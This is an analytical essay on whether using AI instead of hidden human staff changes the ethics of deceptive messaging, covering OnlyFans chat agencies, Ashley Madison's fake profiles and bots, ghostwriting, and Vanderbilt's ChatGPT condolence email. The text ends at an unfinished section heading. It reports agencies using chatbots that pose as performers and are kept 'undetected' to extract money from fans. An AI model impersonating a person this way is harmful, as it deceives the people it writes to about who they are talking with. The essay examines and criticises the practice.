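# Does replacing human staff with AI change the ethics of a deceptive practice?

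## Hidden staff, fan chats and the arrival of AI

Much writing goes out under the name of someone who did not write it. Speechwriters draft for politicians, and assistants answer letters for busy executives. On adult subscription sites, hired workers called chatters answer fans' private messages while posing as the performer, and the fan often believes that the performer is typing. Since 2023 companies have sold software that does the chatter's job using large language models, AI systems that learn from huge quantities of text to write their own replies. A common defence of the switch is that it changes nothing morally, because the fan was already writing to a stranger and a program is only a different stranger. To judge that defence, one needs to know how the trade worked before AI and which parts of it the software took over.

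In this report, the principal is the person or firm that decides to send the messages and on whose behalf they are written. The recipient is the person who reads them and may be deceived. Substitution means replacing the human staff with AI in a practice that was already deceptive, while the principal and the purpose stay the same.

### How an agency runs a performer's inbox

The best-documented case is OnlyFans, a subscription site that opened in 2016 and carries mostly pornography. Performers, whom the site calls creators, sell access to their pages for between $4.99 and $50 a month, according to Reuters' 2024 report *AI bots talk dirty so OnlyFans stars don’t have to*. OnlyFans keeps 20% of what creators earn. Fans also pay for private messages and for locked pictures and videos sent in them, and they leave tips. In VICE's *Think You’re Messaging an OnlyFans Star?*, Aamir Kamal, who runs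 an agency, says creators can make 50 to 60% of their earnings this way. Chat is therefore the main product for many accounts, and it takes far more hours than filming.

Management agencies sell those hours. The performer signs a contract, gives the agency access to the account and keeps supplying photographs and videos, while the agency promotes the account and chats with fans. A BBC investigation in 2026 heard from 60 British creators and followed a private Telegram group of 24,000 agents, where members traded advice on signing creators and taking control of their accounts, often by threatening violence. Eastern Eye reported from the same investigation that some contracts gave agencies up to 70% of earnings. This matters for deciding who the principal is, because some performers choose to hire ghostwriters and can stop when they want, while others may have little say over what goes out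 in their name.

Kamal said each account manager at the agency looks after 10 to 15 creators and supervises chatters and social media staff. His chatters work eight-hour shifts and handle three or four creators' inboxes at a time. Another chatter told VICE that an agency had once given him seven, "which isn't functional at all". Most of the workers are in lower-wage countries such as the Philippines, India, Pakistan and Nigeria. *AI is coming for the OnlyFans chat industry* (Sternlicht, 2024) put the reported pay at about $3 an hour, for shifts of up to 12 hours, six days a week. In the BBC report *‘Icky and heartbreaking’* (Vallance, 2026), a woman in the Philippines said she had started on less than $2 an hour and later found an agency that paid her a little under $4.

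Her job was to sell pictures and videos. Her employers set targets of hundreds of dollars in sales per shift, and she sexted several fans at once to meet those targets. Agencies give their chatters scripts and keep notes on each fan, so that whoever comes on shift can continue the conversation. An undercover journalist quotes one agency's manual in *Sex workers, ‘chatters’ and the dark art of deception on OnlyFans*. Chatters were told to win the fan's trust and make him "dream and hope that they can still get a real girlfriend". A chatter whom VICE calls Luke said he finds out what a subscriber likes, works it into the conversation, and changes the subject when the subscriber asks for a picture the agency does not have.

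To see where the money goes, suppose that a chatter on $2 an hour sells $300 worth of pictures in an eight-hour shift. OnlyFans keeps $60. An agency with a 70% contract takes $168 of the remaining $240 and leaves the performer $72. The chatter's wage for the whole shift is $16, which comes out of the agency's share. (The sales figure is invented, but it fits the targets that Vallance's source described.)

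Not every account runs like this. One agency that VICE interviewed refuses to answer messages for its creators and says it has lost clients as a result. Isla Moon, who made $5 million on the site in 2023, told Sternlicht that she owes part of her success to fans knowing that they are chatting with her personally. If she is right, fans are paying partly for who writes the messages. Two fans who sued OnlyFans similarly said they would have paid less or not subscribed at all had they known about chatters, according to 404 Media's *OnlyFans Sued After Two Guys Realized They Might Not Actually Be Talking*.

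### What the software took over

AI entered this trade in stages. In the first, software drafts a reply and a person sends it. Botly, an Australian company founded in 2023, charged $15 a month for a program that reads a subscriber's question and the chat history, then puts a suggested answer in the OnlyFans message box. The chatter or creator can edit the answer or send it unchanged. Botly told Reuters that its software was used in more than 100,000 chats a month, mostly for agencies.

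ChatPersona, which Sternlicht covered when it was eight months old, worked on the same principle at a larger scale. Its founder, Kunal Anand, trained the bot on chats that top creators shared with him, so that it could both imitate a performer and sell. More than 110 agencies were buying its largest package, which covered 10,000 chats, and some bought another every few days. People still pressed "send", but one person could be in hundreds of conversations at once instead of a handful.

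A chatter using a drafting tool to handle 200 open conversations, each needing a reply every five minutes, would have to send 40 replies a minute, or one every second and a half. Nobody can read a fan's message, judge the draft and correct it in that time. A chatter with four inboxes and the same tool is still a writer with an assistant, but someone clicking through hundreds of chats contributes little beyond the click, even though "a human sends it" in both cases.

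In the second degree, the software handles the routine part of the conversation and people take the rest. FlirtFlow, built by the American firm NEO Agency, had what the agency's chief executive, Luc Jaris, called a conversational mode. It opened with small talk to learn where a fan lived, why he disliked his boss and what his dog's name was. Without such details, Jaris asked Reuters, "How are you supposed to get money out of him?" He thought the bot was most useful on accounts so busy that 14 chatters could not keep up. It was more likely to arouse suspicion on small accounts, where fans were used to close personal attention, and he still preferred people for fans with particular tastes, such as domination. A human chatter collects the same facts for the same reason, so FlirtFlow's small talk is a clear example of substitution.

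In the third degree, AI handles the whole conversation without a person. The 2024 reports do not quite agree on whether FlirtFlow worked this way. In April Sternlicht wrote that customers of both ChatPersona and FlirtFlow employed people to press "send". In July Jaris told Reuters that FlirtFlow could compose and send messages with no human help, and that OnlyFans would not detect it. The product may have changed in those three months, or Jaris may have been more willing to say it could run without people. He was also selling FlirtFlow, so he had a reason to exaggerate both this claim and his remark that the bot could flirt better than people. He said about half of NEO Agency's roughly 70 creators were using FlirtFlow by then, as were dozens more at about 20 other agencies.

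Unleash, an agency that managed over 200 creators and had paid for the technology, was less sure of it. Titouan Urli, a cofounder, liked the extra income but kept staff in the United States and Germany to watch the AI's chats. According to Sternlicht, their job was to make sure the technology ran undetected, so the supervision protected fans only incidentally. At that point neither ChatPersona nor FlirtFlow had worked out what its bot should do when a fan brought up something like self-harm.

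### AI chatting in 2026

Two years later, the evidence suggests wider use, but none of it measures what share of accounts or messages involve AI. In *The Real-Life Replicant Hunter*, Ditto (2026) interviewed Tanner O'Donnell, who tests AI systems for weaknesses and in his spare time tricks flirting bots into revealing themselves. Ditto writes that creators now use such bots to manage clients from the first direct message. O'Donnell says most clients seem not to know, and many who do know seem not to mind. Because he goes looking for bots, his impressions are better evidence of how good the bots have become than of how many there are.

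Two other sources fit this picture but do not measure it. Arntz (2026), in *Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human*, described accounts whose personalized replies and voice notes make it hard to tell whether a person is there, so the "may" in his title is appropriate. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, quotes a forum user as saying that "everything is agencies and chatbots" now. According to the study, the growth of OnlyFans and its agencies is drawing away the people whom romance fraudsters used to target, and some of the fraudsters have started selling automation to the agencies. One forum user's boast or complaint can't show how common chatbots are, but the trade in automation suggests that some agencies are buying it.

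Human chatters still work in the industry. The woman in Vallance's report was doing the job by hand, and *Meet the Kenyan Chatters Powering $7B OnlyFans industry*, published by Africa Uncensored in November 2026, covers workers in Kenya who pose as creators to persuade fans to spend more. Popular accounts in 2026 probably use a mixture of people and programs. A fan who writes to one may reach the performer, a chatter, a chatter approving a program's drafts, or a program alone, and can't easily tell which.

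Some performers sell the AI openly instead. In October 2026 Lily Phillips launched a $9.99 AI twin that offers fans personalized chats, pictures, videos and live cam calls, according to IBTimes UK's *OnlyFans Star Lily Phillips Launches $9.99 AI Sex Twin* (2026). Amouranth, one of the site's biggest names, had earlier launched a chatbot that reportedly made $34,000 on its first day, according to Passionfruit's *The Ins and Outs of Using AI on Onlyfans Without Being Banned*. Buyers of these products know they are getting a machine, so an agency that hides its bot cannot claim that nobody would pay for a disclosed one.

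### What the platforms allow

In 2024 OnlyFans appeared to forbid all three degrees. Reuters quoted this sentence from its terms of service: "You cannot use an AI chatbot to write chats or direct messages." When WIRED later checked the terms, it found no mention of chatbots. While the sentence was in force, vendors got round it by having a person send the messages. Kyle Hartley, Botly's founder, argued that the ban didn't cover his product because a person still had to send each message by hand. That is a weak reading, because the sentence is about who writes the messages, and a person who clicks on a finished draft has not written it. Others in the business still took a looser view, and Passionfruit lists AI-generated chat scripts among the approved uses.

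OnlyFans' terms dated 5 May 2026 require creators to caption AI-generated content "clearly and conspicuously" with a tag such as #ai, according to ConductAtlas' *AI Generated Content Must Be Labeled* (2026), an entry in an independent archive of platform contracts. Captions usually accompany pictures and videos, and the clause leaves open whether a private message needs one and what became of the 2024 sentence. If OnlyFans did apply the rule to chat, every AI-written reply would need a tag, and hidden AI chatting would clearly break the terms. Hidden, a smaller competitor, has a clearer rule. Its *Can I post AI-generated content?* tells creators that messages must come from them and that they may not use a chatbot to write them.

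OnlyFans has been much more relaxed about human help. Under its terms, as summarized in ConductAtlas' *OnlyFans Terms of Service*, creators are legally responsible for everything they upload, whether or not someone else helps run the account. The company thus expects that other people will sometimes help. Together with the 2024 ban, this means that at least one business with a great deal of money at stake treated a hidden machine as worse than a hidden person. It is doubtful how much moral weight this carries, because OnlyFans sells itself on direct contact with performers and so had commercial reasons to dislike bots. It also declined to answer Reuters' questions about AI.

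### Lying, deceiving and withholding

People who argue about fan chats tend to use "lie", "deceive" and "not tell" interchangeably, so their arguments quickly go wrong. James Edwin Mahon's entry on lying and deception in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the traditional definition of lying, which is making a statement to another person that you believe to be false, with the intention that they believe it is true. A chatter who types "of course it's me, silly" when a fan asks whether it is really her meets every part of that definition.

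To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief, and it can be done without saying anything false. Suppose a fan writes "good night" and the chatter replies with only a selfie that the performer took in bed three weeks earlier. The fan goes to sleep believing that she was there and thought of him, as the agency intended, so the agency has deceived him.

A chatter can also lie to a fan without deceiving him, because deception requires the fan to end up with a false belief. If a fan has read about chatters and takes "of course it's me" as part of the game, a chatter who hoped he would believe it has lied, on the traditional definition, but has not deceived him. If O'Donnell is right that many clients know about the bots and do not mind, those clients may be in the same position.

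Withholding information is weaker than either. A performer who answers every message personally but never mentions that an agency edits the videos is withholding information, but has not set out to give fans a false belief. Philosophers disagree about whether knowingly letting someone go on believing something false counts as deception. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, whose 1977 paper Mahon discusses, held that a person can deceive by omission. The opposite view would not help an agency much in a fan chat, even if the agency never said who was typing. The performer's name and face are at the top of the screen and the messages are in the first person, so the agency has done a good deal to create the false belief that it then leaves uncorrected.

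Under these definitions, chatters and bots may differ in whether they lie. Lying requires a speaker who believes that the statement is false, and it is disputed whether a language model believes anything, so it is unclear whether a bot that writes "it's me" is lying. The fan is deceived either way, because the agency that sets up the bot intends the fan to believe that the performer is writing, and it brings this about with software just as it did with staff.

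The same question about replacing hidden staff comes up in ghostwriting, romance scams, automated sales calls and fake dating profiles, where the person in the picture may not exist. An undercover reporter for The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2023) played a 58-year-old called "PaintStrokes" and had five minutes to think of something that would keep a 62-year-old man writing. The four practices differ in how much the audience already knows and in what a recipient who is mistaken could lose, so comparing them helps test a defence that people usually offer for one trade at a time.

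## The argument that AI adds nothing new

An agency that replaces its chatters with software can argue that fans were writing to a stranger before and still are. This defense leaves out most of the reasoning. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Having hidden staff write to recipients in someone else's name has a certain moral status. It may be acceptable, slightly wrong or very wrong.
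2. Substitution changes only who or what writes the messages.
3. Who or what writes the messages makes no moral difference.
4. So the practice keeps its moral status after substitution.

The nothing-new argument is valid, so anyone who accepts its premises has to accept its conclusion. Few people will dispute the first premise, because it doesn't commit them to any view of chatters. The claim that only the writer changes is about what agencies do, and someone with access to an agency's inboxes could check it by comparing messages from before and after the switch to AI. The claim that the writer doesn't matter is a moral one, which this comparison wouldn't settle.

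### Excusing and condemning

If replacing human chatters with AI doesn't change the ethics, AI chatting is acceptable only if the human version was, and people can disagree about that. An agency owner might argue that the bot is fine because everybody tolerated the chatters. A fan who felt cheated when he learned about chatters might argue that the bot is as wrong as they were. Both assume that AI changes nothing, but the owner's argument also depends on the old practice having been acceptable.

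The owner can't show this just by pointing to how long the practice has lasted. People tolerate a practice only if they know about it. The two fans who sued OnlyFans had not known about chatters, so their months of paying without complaint are no evidence that they accepted the arrangement. The platform's tolerance is also weak evidence, since OnlyFans takes a cut of whatever the chatters sell.

Defenders sometimes accuse critics of inconsistency, saying that people who never objected to the human chatters have no right to object to the bots. This may be a fair charge against some critics. But a critic can resolve the inconsistency by objecting to both, which leaves the agency worse off because it must then defend the chatters as well.

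### What "nothing new" can mean

The claim that AI adds nothing new may mean that AI introduces no new kind of wrong, since the agency deceives fans for money as it always did. It may instead mean that no single exchange is more wrong than before. It could also mean that the practice as a whole does no more wrong than before, counting all the exchanges and their effects on third parties. People confuse these claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

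Suppose a chatter, posing as the performer, tells a fan that she filmed a video for him that morning. The video is two years old and the agency has sold it to hundreds of people. The fan pays $30. On a normal shift the chatter does this to 20 fans. The agency then buys software that sends the same message, at the same price, to 400 fans a shift. (The figures are invented.)

The agency is still lying to fans to get their money, so the kind of wrong has not changed. Each exchange is also no worse than before, since each fan ends up with the same false belief and loses $30. But the agency now deceives 400 people a shift instead of 20, and takes $12,000 from them instead of $600, so AI increases the total wrong in this case.

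The agency could reply that the extra 380 fans would have heard the same lie from another agency's chatters. If so, the trade as a whole may be doing no more wrong than before, although this agency is certainly doing more. The reply depends on how many lonely people were already paying for such chats, and an agency that makes it ought to have some evidence.

I fixed the wrongness of each exchange by assumption, which real cases won't do.

 

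Even if Luc Jaris was right that his bot flirted better than people, and fans spent more per chat as a result, the wrong would still be of a familiar kind.

The premises support these claims unequally. If it makes no moral difference who writes a message, then a message from a program is no more wrong than the same message from a chatter, and wrong in the same way. But this premise doesn't establish how many messages the agency sends. To show that total wrongness stays the same, the agency also needs the premise that substitution changes only the writer, and so that it keeps writing to about as many people about as often as before. That premise was probably false for agencies that used ChatPersona to multiply their conversations.

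### An older quarrel about computers

Philosophers were debating a general version of this question long before language models. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), James Moor observed that computers give people new capabilities and therefore new choices. Often no policy covers those choices, or the existing policies seem inadequate, and he called this a policy vacuum. He thought people usually could not fill it just by applying an existing ethical theory, because they are often also confused about what they are dealing with.

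The dispute over whether Botly broke the OnlyFans chatbot ban shows both problems on a small scale. OnlyFans had a policy, but applying it meant deciding whether a person who clicks on a finished draft has written it, which nobody had needed to decide before.

In *Is Computer Ethics Unique?* (1996), Walter Maner tried to show that some moral problems belong to computing alone. He distinguished a weaker view, that computers transform some issues so much that they deserve separate study, from a stronger view, that computers create entirely new issues found nowhere else. He mostly defended the stronger one. He counted an issue as unique only if it essentially involved computing technology, exploited some unique property of that technology, and could not have arisen without it. For some of his examples, he claimed only that the issue would not have arisen in its present, highly altered form.

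Maner's test was to look for a satisfactory analogy that involved some machine other than a computer and from which moral intuitions carried over easily. On 19 September 1989, for instance, a computer system at a hospital in Washington, D.C. broke down because it stored the number of days since 1 January 1900 in a space that could hold no number larger than 32,767, and that day was number 32,768. A car's odometer also runs out of digits and goes back to zero, but Maner rejected the comparison because the engine and brakes keep working when it does.

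The nothing-new argument compares a computer with a person, which is not quite the comparison Maner had in mind, but his second requirement is still useful. Moral intuitions, at least about the lie, carry over very easily from the chatter to the bot. Anyone who thought it wrong for a chatter to type "of course it's me" needs no new principle to object when software sends the same words. By this measure, hidden AI chatting is not a unique moral problem.

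An agency can draw only limited support from this argument. Maner wrote that he no longer believed problems merely aggravated by computers deserved special status, but an aggravated problem is still a worse one. One of his own examples, a programmer's thefts too small for account holders to notice, is recognizably theft. So a critic can concede that hidden AI chatting raises no new question for moral philosophy and still think there is now far more to object to.

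Maner also discussed a version of the nothing-new argument that is used to condemn a practice. An administrator at Brown University had reportedly called software piracy "ethically indistinguishable from shoplifting or theft". Maner thought this was a mistake, because a shoplifter deprives the shop of the goods, while someone who copies a program leaves the owner with a perfectly good one. The owner may have lost a sale, but that is a different loss from losing the stock. The administrator's comparison was wrong because the kind of loss had changed, as well as the tools. People who condemn AI chatting as the same thing the human chatters did can make this mistake too, and so understate what is wrong with it.

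Floridi and Sanders (2002) questioned Maner's stronger view in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, judging that none of his cases was uncontroversially unique. They thought this was to be expected, because a significant moral issue is unlikely to belong entirely to one field and have no connection with the rest of ethics.

Deborah Johnson (2001), in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, took a middle position. She proposed treating computer-ethical issues as "new species of traditional moral issues". They always involve familiar ideas such as privacy, harm and responsibility, but the computer adds some feature that makes the usual norms hard to apply as they stand. In her example, writing a paper by hand, on a typewriter or on a computer involves different physical events, but the differences have no moral importance. By contrast, someone alone in a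 room can now press a few keys and release a virus that harms thousands of people.

An agency that says it has only changed its tools is comparing the bot to the typewriter. But in Johnson's example, the same person composes the text all three times. When a program handles the small talk by itself, nobody at the agency composes the reply, and perhaps nobody reads it. The typewriter is therefore a poor guide to whether the change matters morally, though this doesn't prove that the change does matter.

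Johnson also separated actions that computers make possible from actions that they only make easier. A shop could always have recorded every sale by hand, at great trouble and expense, and computers made this instant and effortless. Chat software seems only to make deception easier, since an agency could already deceive as many fans as it liked if it hired enough chatters.

She considered what she called the traditionalist account, on which people should deal with a new technology by extending the norms they already have. Lawyers did this when they extended property law to cover software. She thought the account partly right, since it draws on experience, but objected that the process is never as mechanical as it sounds. People must first decide what the new thing is, and their answer often settles the moral question without their noticing. For example, how private an email ought to be depends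 on whether one thinks of it as a postcard, a letter or a phone call. She also objected that always copying old arrangements onto new technology means presuming "that we currently have an ideal moral world".

This is a strong objection to using the nothing-new argument as an excuse. Someone who reasons that OnlyFans should allow bots because it lets creators have human help treats the tolerance of hidden chatters as settled, although hardly anyone had asked the fans. On Johnson's view, the arrival of bots is a chance to reconsider the old arrangement. A platform that has to write a rule about chatbots could also decide that fans should be told when a hired stranger is answering. The objection does not apply to a fan who says that both practices are wrong, because that fan has already judged the old one.

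A new species can differ slightly or enormously from its ancestors, and Johnson's comparison with biology doesn't settle which. Floridi and Sanders also complained that she had chosen the conservative answer without arguing for it. Their complaint is fair for fan chats. Hidden AI chatting is probably a new species of an old deception, but one can agree with that without knowing how much worse it is.

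### Ashley Madison and the question of who typed

The argument that AI adds nothing new is strongest in consumer law, where regulators often ask whether a seller deceived buyers, not who typed the words. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A firm breaks it by misrepresenting a material fact, roughly one that bears on the buyer's decision, whether a clerk or a computer delivers the misrepresentation. Some newer laws do single out bots. The FTC's case against the dating site Ashley Madison is a useful test of the argument because the site used both people and software.

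Ashley Madison was a website for people who wanted affairs. Men could join for free but had to buy credits before they could write to a woman. In the summer of 2015, hackers calling themselves the Impact Team published the site's customer data, followed by company emails and source code. In *The Fembots of Ashley Madison*, published by the technology site Gizmodo, the reporter Annalee Newitz quoted leaked emails in which managers arranged for staff and contractors to write fake female profiles, known inside the company as Angels. A July 2013 status report listed 500 finished Angels for India and others on the way for Japan, the Netherlands and Portugal.

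That article also estimated that only about 12,000 real women had been active on the site, but Newitz soon withdrew the figure. In Gizmodo's *Ashley Madison Code Shows More Women, and More Bots*, Newitz explained that the columns behind it recorded when bots had last contacted members, not what members had done. The new analysis found 70,572 accounts marked as hosts for bots, 43 of them male. Bots had sent mail to about 20 million men and approached about 11 million in chat. The bots were crude, opening with a line picked at random from a list that included "u busy?" and "anybody home? lol".

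A quick reading of the press coverage suggests that staff first wrote the fake women's profiles and that software then replaced the staff. Kushner (2016), in *Scammers and Spammers*, comes closest to this account. He reported that staff had been getting writer's block making profiles one at a time, and that in 2013 the company turned to building them in bulk. Salon (2015) quoted a later article in which Newitz wrote that special software had generated the Angels in batches.

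The emails complicate this account. In June 2013 Noel Biderman, then the chief executive, told his managers that he had asked them more than a year and a half earlier to automate the writing of profiles. "Our ability to productize this approach failed", he wrote, and he wanted them to hire people to write the profiles by hand instead. He also mocked the staff's complaints about a creativity block, so he and Kushner's source, a manager, were probably talking about the same episode, though the manager considered it an improvement and Biderman considered it a mess.

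The dates also do not fit a simple replacement of staff by bots. Quartz's *Ashley Madison, the dating site for adulterers, is being investigated* dates the first fembot, Sensuous Kitten, to as early as 2002, the year the FTC says the site began. If that is right, bots were in use about a decade before the emails about hand-written Angels. The date may be wrong, because writers on the case use "bot" loosely. A former employee said in a lawsuit that the company had asked her to make 1,000 fake profiles. Kushner calls what she made "sexbots", while Light (2016), in *The Rise of Speculative Devices*, describes the same sort of work as creating profiles, which bots then used as their identities. Using "bot" for both a profile that someone typed and a program that sends messages makes it easy to imagine that one replaced the other.

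The leaked emails showed that the company was still paying people to chat with men on the site after the programs started. In 2015 an engineer considered moving from software to people, and sketched a scheme for paying real women 5% of what a man spent if they engaged him soon after he bought credits. The company does not seem to have used it.

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) alleges that the company used staff and software during the same period, and does not describe software replacing staff. According to the FTC, until August 2014 the company used "engager profiles", which staff created from the photographs and details of real members who had been inactive for a year or more. The FTC put their number at 28,417 in 2014, all but three of them female. (This is well short of Newitz's count, but the two may have used different dates or definitions.)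 The profiles sent men without credits "winks, automated replies, and stock messages", so software sent at least some of the messages.

Even the FTC did not carefully distinguish automated replies from messages written by staff. In a plain-language account of the case for businesses, it described fake profiles "created by staff who communicated as if they were actual female users" but did not mention the automated replies, so a reader would assume that employees had typed everything.

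Ashley Madison is therefore a poor example of strict substitution, because people and programs worked side by side. But it is a better test of whether the writer matters than a handover would have been, because one company used both on the same customers for the same purpose. The FTC alleged in a single count that the company had led members to believe that messages came "from actual women interested in communicating with those members", when many did not. It didn't sort the messages by who or what had produced them.

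Kushner's article begins with one of those members, Christopher Russell, a bar owner in Maryland who was going through a divorce. Women kept appearing to take an interest in him, so he paid $100 for 1,000 credits, but the women he answered never wrote back. If employees had typed the come-ons, he would have been just as mistaken about whether a woman was interested and lost the same $100. In this case, the nothing-new argument seems to me correct that using AI changes neither the kind of wrong nor how wrong each message is.

 

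The argument that AI adds nothing new is weaker than it looks, because a buyer may care whether a person or a machine wrote the messages. Russell joined a class action against the company, and he told Kushner that sites should not take people's money "when nobody is on the other end of it". If he would have minded less about a real woman on the payroll, then he held two false beliefs, that a woman was interested in him and that she existed, and an employee's messages would have given him only the first. The FTC did not need to separate these beliefs, since the women were fake either way. A regulator applying the same test can therefore ignore whether a person or a machine wrote the messages in one case and find it central in another.

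The Ashley Madison case also doesn't support the view that the total amount of deception stays the same. The FTC asked for refunds and for the company to give up its gains, both of which grow with the number of people deceived. More than 1.4 million Americans paid for services on the site between 2002 and 2015. Morris (2016) reports in *Ashley Madison Used Chatbots to Lure Cheaters, Then Threatened to Expose Them* that, according to internal documents, 80% of first purchases came from men trying to communicate with a bot. Light reproduces leaked data in which income fell when the company switched the bots off and rose when it switched them on again.

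No court ruled on any of this, because the company settled. Fortune (2016) reported that the company would pay $1.66 million of a $17.5 million settlement, with the rest suspended because it could not afford more. The settlement also covered lax data security, so the sum can't be treated as a penalty for the fake women alone.

The company had a defence of sorts, because its terms of service disclosed the fabricated profiles. Light found that the terms ran to about 10,340 words and stated that the profiles were "NOT conspicuously identified as such". The terms also promised that the profiles would message only guests, never paying members, but Newitz had found a bot service in the code that seemed to be meant for men who had bought the premium "guaranteed affair". JDI Dating also disclosed its fake profiles, labelling them "virtual cupids", but the FTC still took action against it in October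 2014, which cost the firm $616,000.

In 2016, after an audit confirmed that the company had used bots, its new president, James Millership, said that "bots are widespread in the industry". That would excuse the company only if its customers also knew this, and the men who bought credits to reply to bots presumably did not.

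## Ghostwriting and the defence that everyone knows

Ashley Madison's president excused the bots by saying how common they were. Comparing hidden chatters to ghostwriters is a better defence. Presidents read speeches that other people wrote, celebrities publish memoirs they did not write, and hardly anyone calls this fraud. If fan chats are like ghostwriting, the nothing-new argument starts from an acceptable practice, and the AI version is acceptable too.

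Ghostwriting has never been entirely respectable. Anderson (2026), in *What if I told you the ‘AI slop’ debate*, traces the word to a 1908 newspaper story about an anonymous writer who earned $5,000 for helping a society woman with a book. She notes that scholars in the mid-20th century could still use "forgery" and "ghostwriting" interchangeably. When the actress Millie Bobby Brown published a ghostwritten novel in 2023, one reader told her online that she should be ashamed and that the ghostwriter's name belonged on the cover.

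The trade's usual defence is that the ghostwriter agreed to the arrangement and got paid. That is a good answer to a complaint on the ghostwriter's behalf, but it does not settle whether anyone deceived the reader, who was never a party to the contract.

### Why people accept speechwriters

On 28 January 1986 Ronald Reagan spoke on television about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Peggy Noonan, a White House speechwriter, had written the address. Few people who learn this feel cheated, apparently for three reasons.

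Most of Reagan's listeners knew that presidents employ speechwriters, so few believed he had written the words himself. Presidential speechwriting is an accepted convention, meaning a practice of hidden authorship that misleads few people because its audience generally knows about it. Reagan also approved the text and had to answer for it, so the promise of more shuttle flights was his and not Noonan's. The content was meant to be his too, since Noonan's job was to find words for what he wanted to say.

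These reasons can serve as tests for other kinds of hidden authorship:

- **Knowledge:** does the audience know that someone else may have written the text?
- **Approval:** does the named person approve the text and answer for it?
- **Content:** do the opinions, memories or feelings in it really belong to the named person?

An audience that knows about ghostwriting has no false belief about who chose the words. By convention, putting your name to a text means "I stand by this" rather than "I wrote this". Reagan's listeners thought he meant what he was saying, and they were right only because he had approved the speech and agreed with it. Readers who know about ghostwriting can therefore still be mistaken, if the named person does not stand by the text.

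### Memoirs, medical articles and condolences

A celebrity memoir usually passes the tests, but less clearly than a speech does. The ghostwriter is often named in the acknowledgments or in small print on the cover, and the memories are the celebrity's own. The weak point is whether the celebrity really approved the text. Anderson reports that Kristi Noem, the former US homeland security secretary, blamed her ghostwriter for a passage in her memoir saying that she had met Kim Jong Un. David Agus, a physician, likewise held his ghostwriter responsible for plagiarism in his popular science books. An author who disowns a passage when it causes trouble gives up the defence that made ghostwriting acceptable, because readers were supposed to be able to rely on the name even if somebody else wrote the text.

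Medical ghostwriting is much worse. In 2009 The New York Times reported on court documents showing that ghostwriters paid by the drug company Wyeth had played a major part in 26 scientific papers supporting hormone therapy for women. Doctors signed such papers, and a doctor who had read and approved one could defend it if a journal asked, so the paper might pass the approval test. But the message was the company's, and the readers were doctors deciding what to prescribe, who took the signature as a sign of independent judgment.

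Medical editors have rules against ghostwriting. According to *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), an author must contribute significantly to the research, draft or critically revise the text, approve it and take responsibility for all of it. Editors would hardly need such rules if every reader already treated the names on a paper as a formality. Many people in drug companies and medical schools presumably knew about the ghostwriting, but that didn't help a family doctor reading the journal. An agency owner who says that everyone knows about chatters may likewise mean everyone in the business.

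Whether a family expects a condolence letter to be ghostwritten depends largely on who signs it. They probably guess that an official drafted a letter from a head of state, but they will assume that an old friend made the effort to write personally. A writer for the Prindle Institute (2023), an ethics centre, argues that a letter loses some of its meaning when someone else writes it, because writing a thank-you note is itself an act of appreciation and thinking about how to express care for people is an act of care.

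That seems right about a friend who hands the whole job to an assistant, but it is easy to take too far. A widower who cannot put a sentence together may ask his sister to help him write to his wife's colleagues, and may think harder about the letter than someone who quickly writes three lines alone. People also buy cards with printed verses and mean every word. So the content test should ask whether the sender did some of the thinking, not whether every phrase is original.

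### Fan chats

Most fan chats run by agencies fail all three tests. Some fans know about chatters, but the two who sued OnlyFans said they had not known, and O'Donnell's impression was that most clients do not know about the bots. The performer usually does not approve the messages, since agency staff write them around the clock and she may never see them. The content is not hers either. A celebrity's ghostwriter asks what happened, but a chatter can tell a fan that the performer missed him today without anyone asking her. A performer who decides what to say and has an assistant type it would do much better on these tests, and some accounts may work that way.

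An agency's best reply is that a fan chat is closer to fiction than to a memoir. Fans of professional wrestling know that the results are scripted, and they would not want a wrestler to stop and say so. A fan who pays for a chat with the same understanding is not deceived when the chatter stays in character.

This is a good defence for messages to that fan. But the agency sends the same messages to fans who believe them, usually without knowing which fans are which, and it may earn most of its money from the believers. Suppose, using invented figures, that an account has 100 paying fans. Seventy know about chatters and spend $20 a month each for fun, while the other 30 think they are getting to know the performer and spend $100 each. The agency can truthfully say that most of its fans know, but $3,000 of its $4,400 monthly revenue comes from those who don't.

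Agencies also behave as if many fans did not know. One manual told chatters to make the fan hope for a real girlfriend, and Unleash employed people to make sure that nobody detected its AI. The White House, by contrast, has never needed staff to hide that it uses speechwriters. If an agency believes that everyone knows, it could disclose the practice once on the subscription page, as a theatre names its actors in the programme without interrupting the play. The agency might worry that the notice would lose it customers. Some might leave because they preferred not to have the fantasy spoiled, but others would leave because they had just found out.

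### Vanderbilt's condolence email

In February 2023 a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University. An office at Vanderbilt University's college of education then emailed students there about the importance of looking after one another. It added in tiny type at the bottom that the message was "paraphrased from OpenAI's ChatGPT", a chatbot released less than three months earlier.

Students were furious. Anderson quotes a senior who saw a "sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write about community because the university couldn't "be bothered to reflect on it". The university apologized and opened an investigation into professionalism and ethics.

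The Vanderbilt case is hard to explain if concealment is the only thing wrong with hidden authorship. Universities often send condolences without disclosing that office staff drafted them for a dean, and students rarely protest. Vanderbilt disclosed its use of AI and got a much worse reaction.

One explanation is that students might not care which administrator wrote an email, but had been relying on somebody at the university to have thought about the dead students. A human ghostwriter more or less guarantees this, because it is hard to write even a dull paragraph about a shooting without thinking about it. The footnote admitting the use of ChatGPT removed that guarantee, so by the content test, the sympathy in the email might not have belonged to anyone.

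There are less flattering explanations for the students' anger. ChatGPT was new and people were suspicious of it, and tiny type makes a disclosure look grudging. The staff had also paraphrased the chatbot's text, so they had presumably given it some thought. If a dean's assistant had written the email, students could also have complained that the dean hadn't reflected on it personally, but probably nobody would have. So we can't tell from the students' anger alone whether AI condolences are worse or only less familiar.

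Some research, however, points the same way as the email. *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* (Givi, Kirk and Hass, 2026) mentions findings that people react more negatively when they learn that a company used AI rather than a human to write to them. The reaction was strongest where people expected personal effort, as when a boss expresses sympathy after a tragedy, and far weaker for routine announcements. People therefore seem to accept human ghostwriters more easily than AI ones in messages from organizations, even when they are told about the AI.

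### Sports Illustrated's missing reviewers

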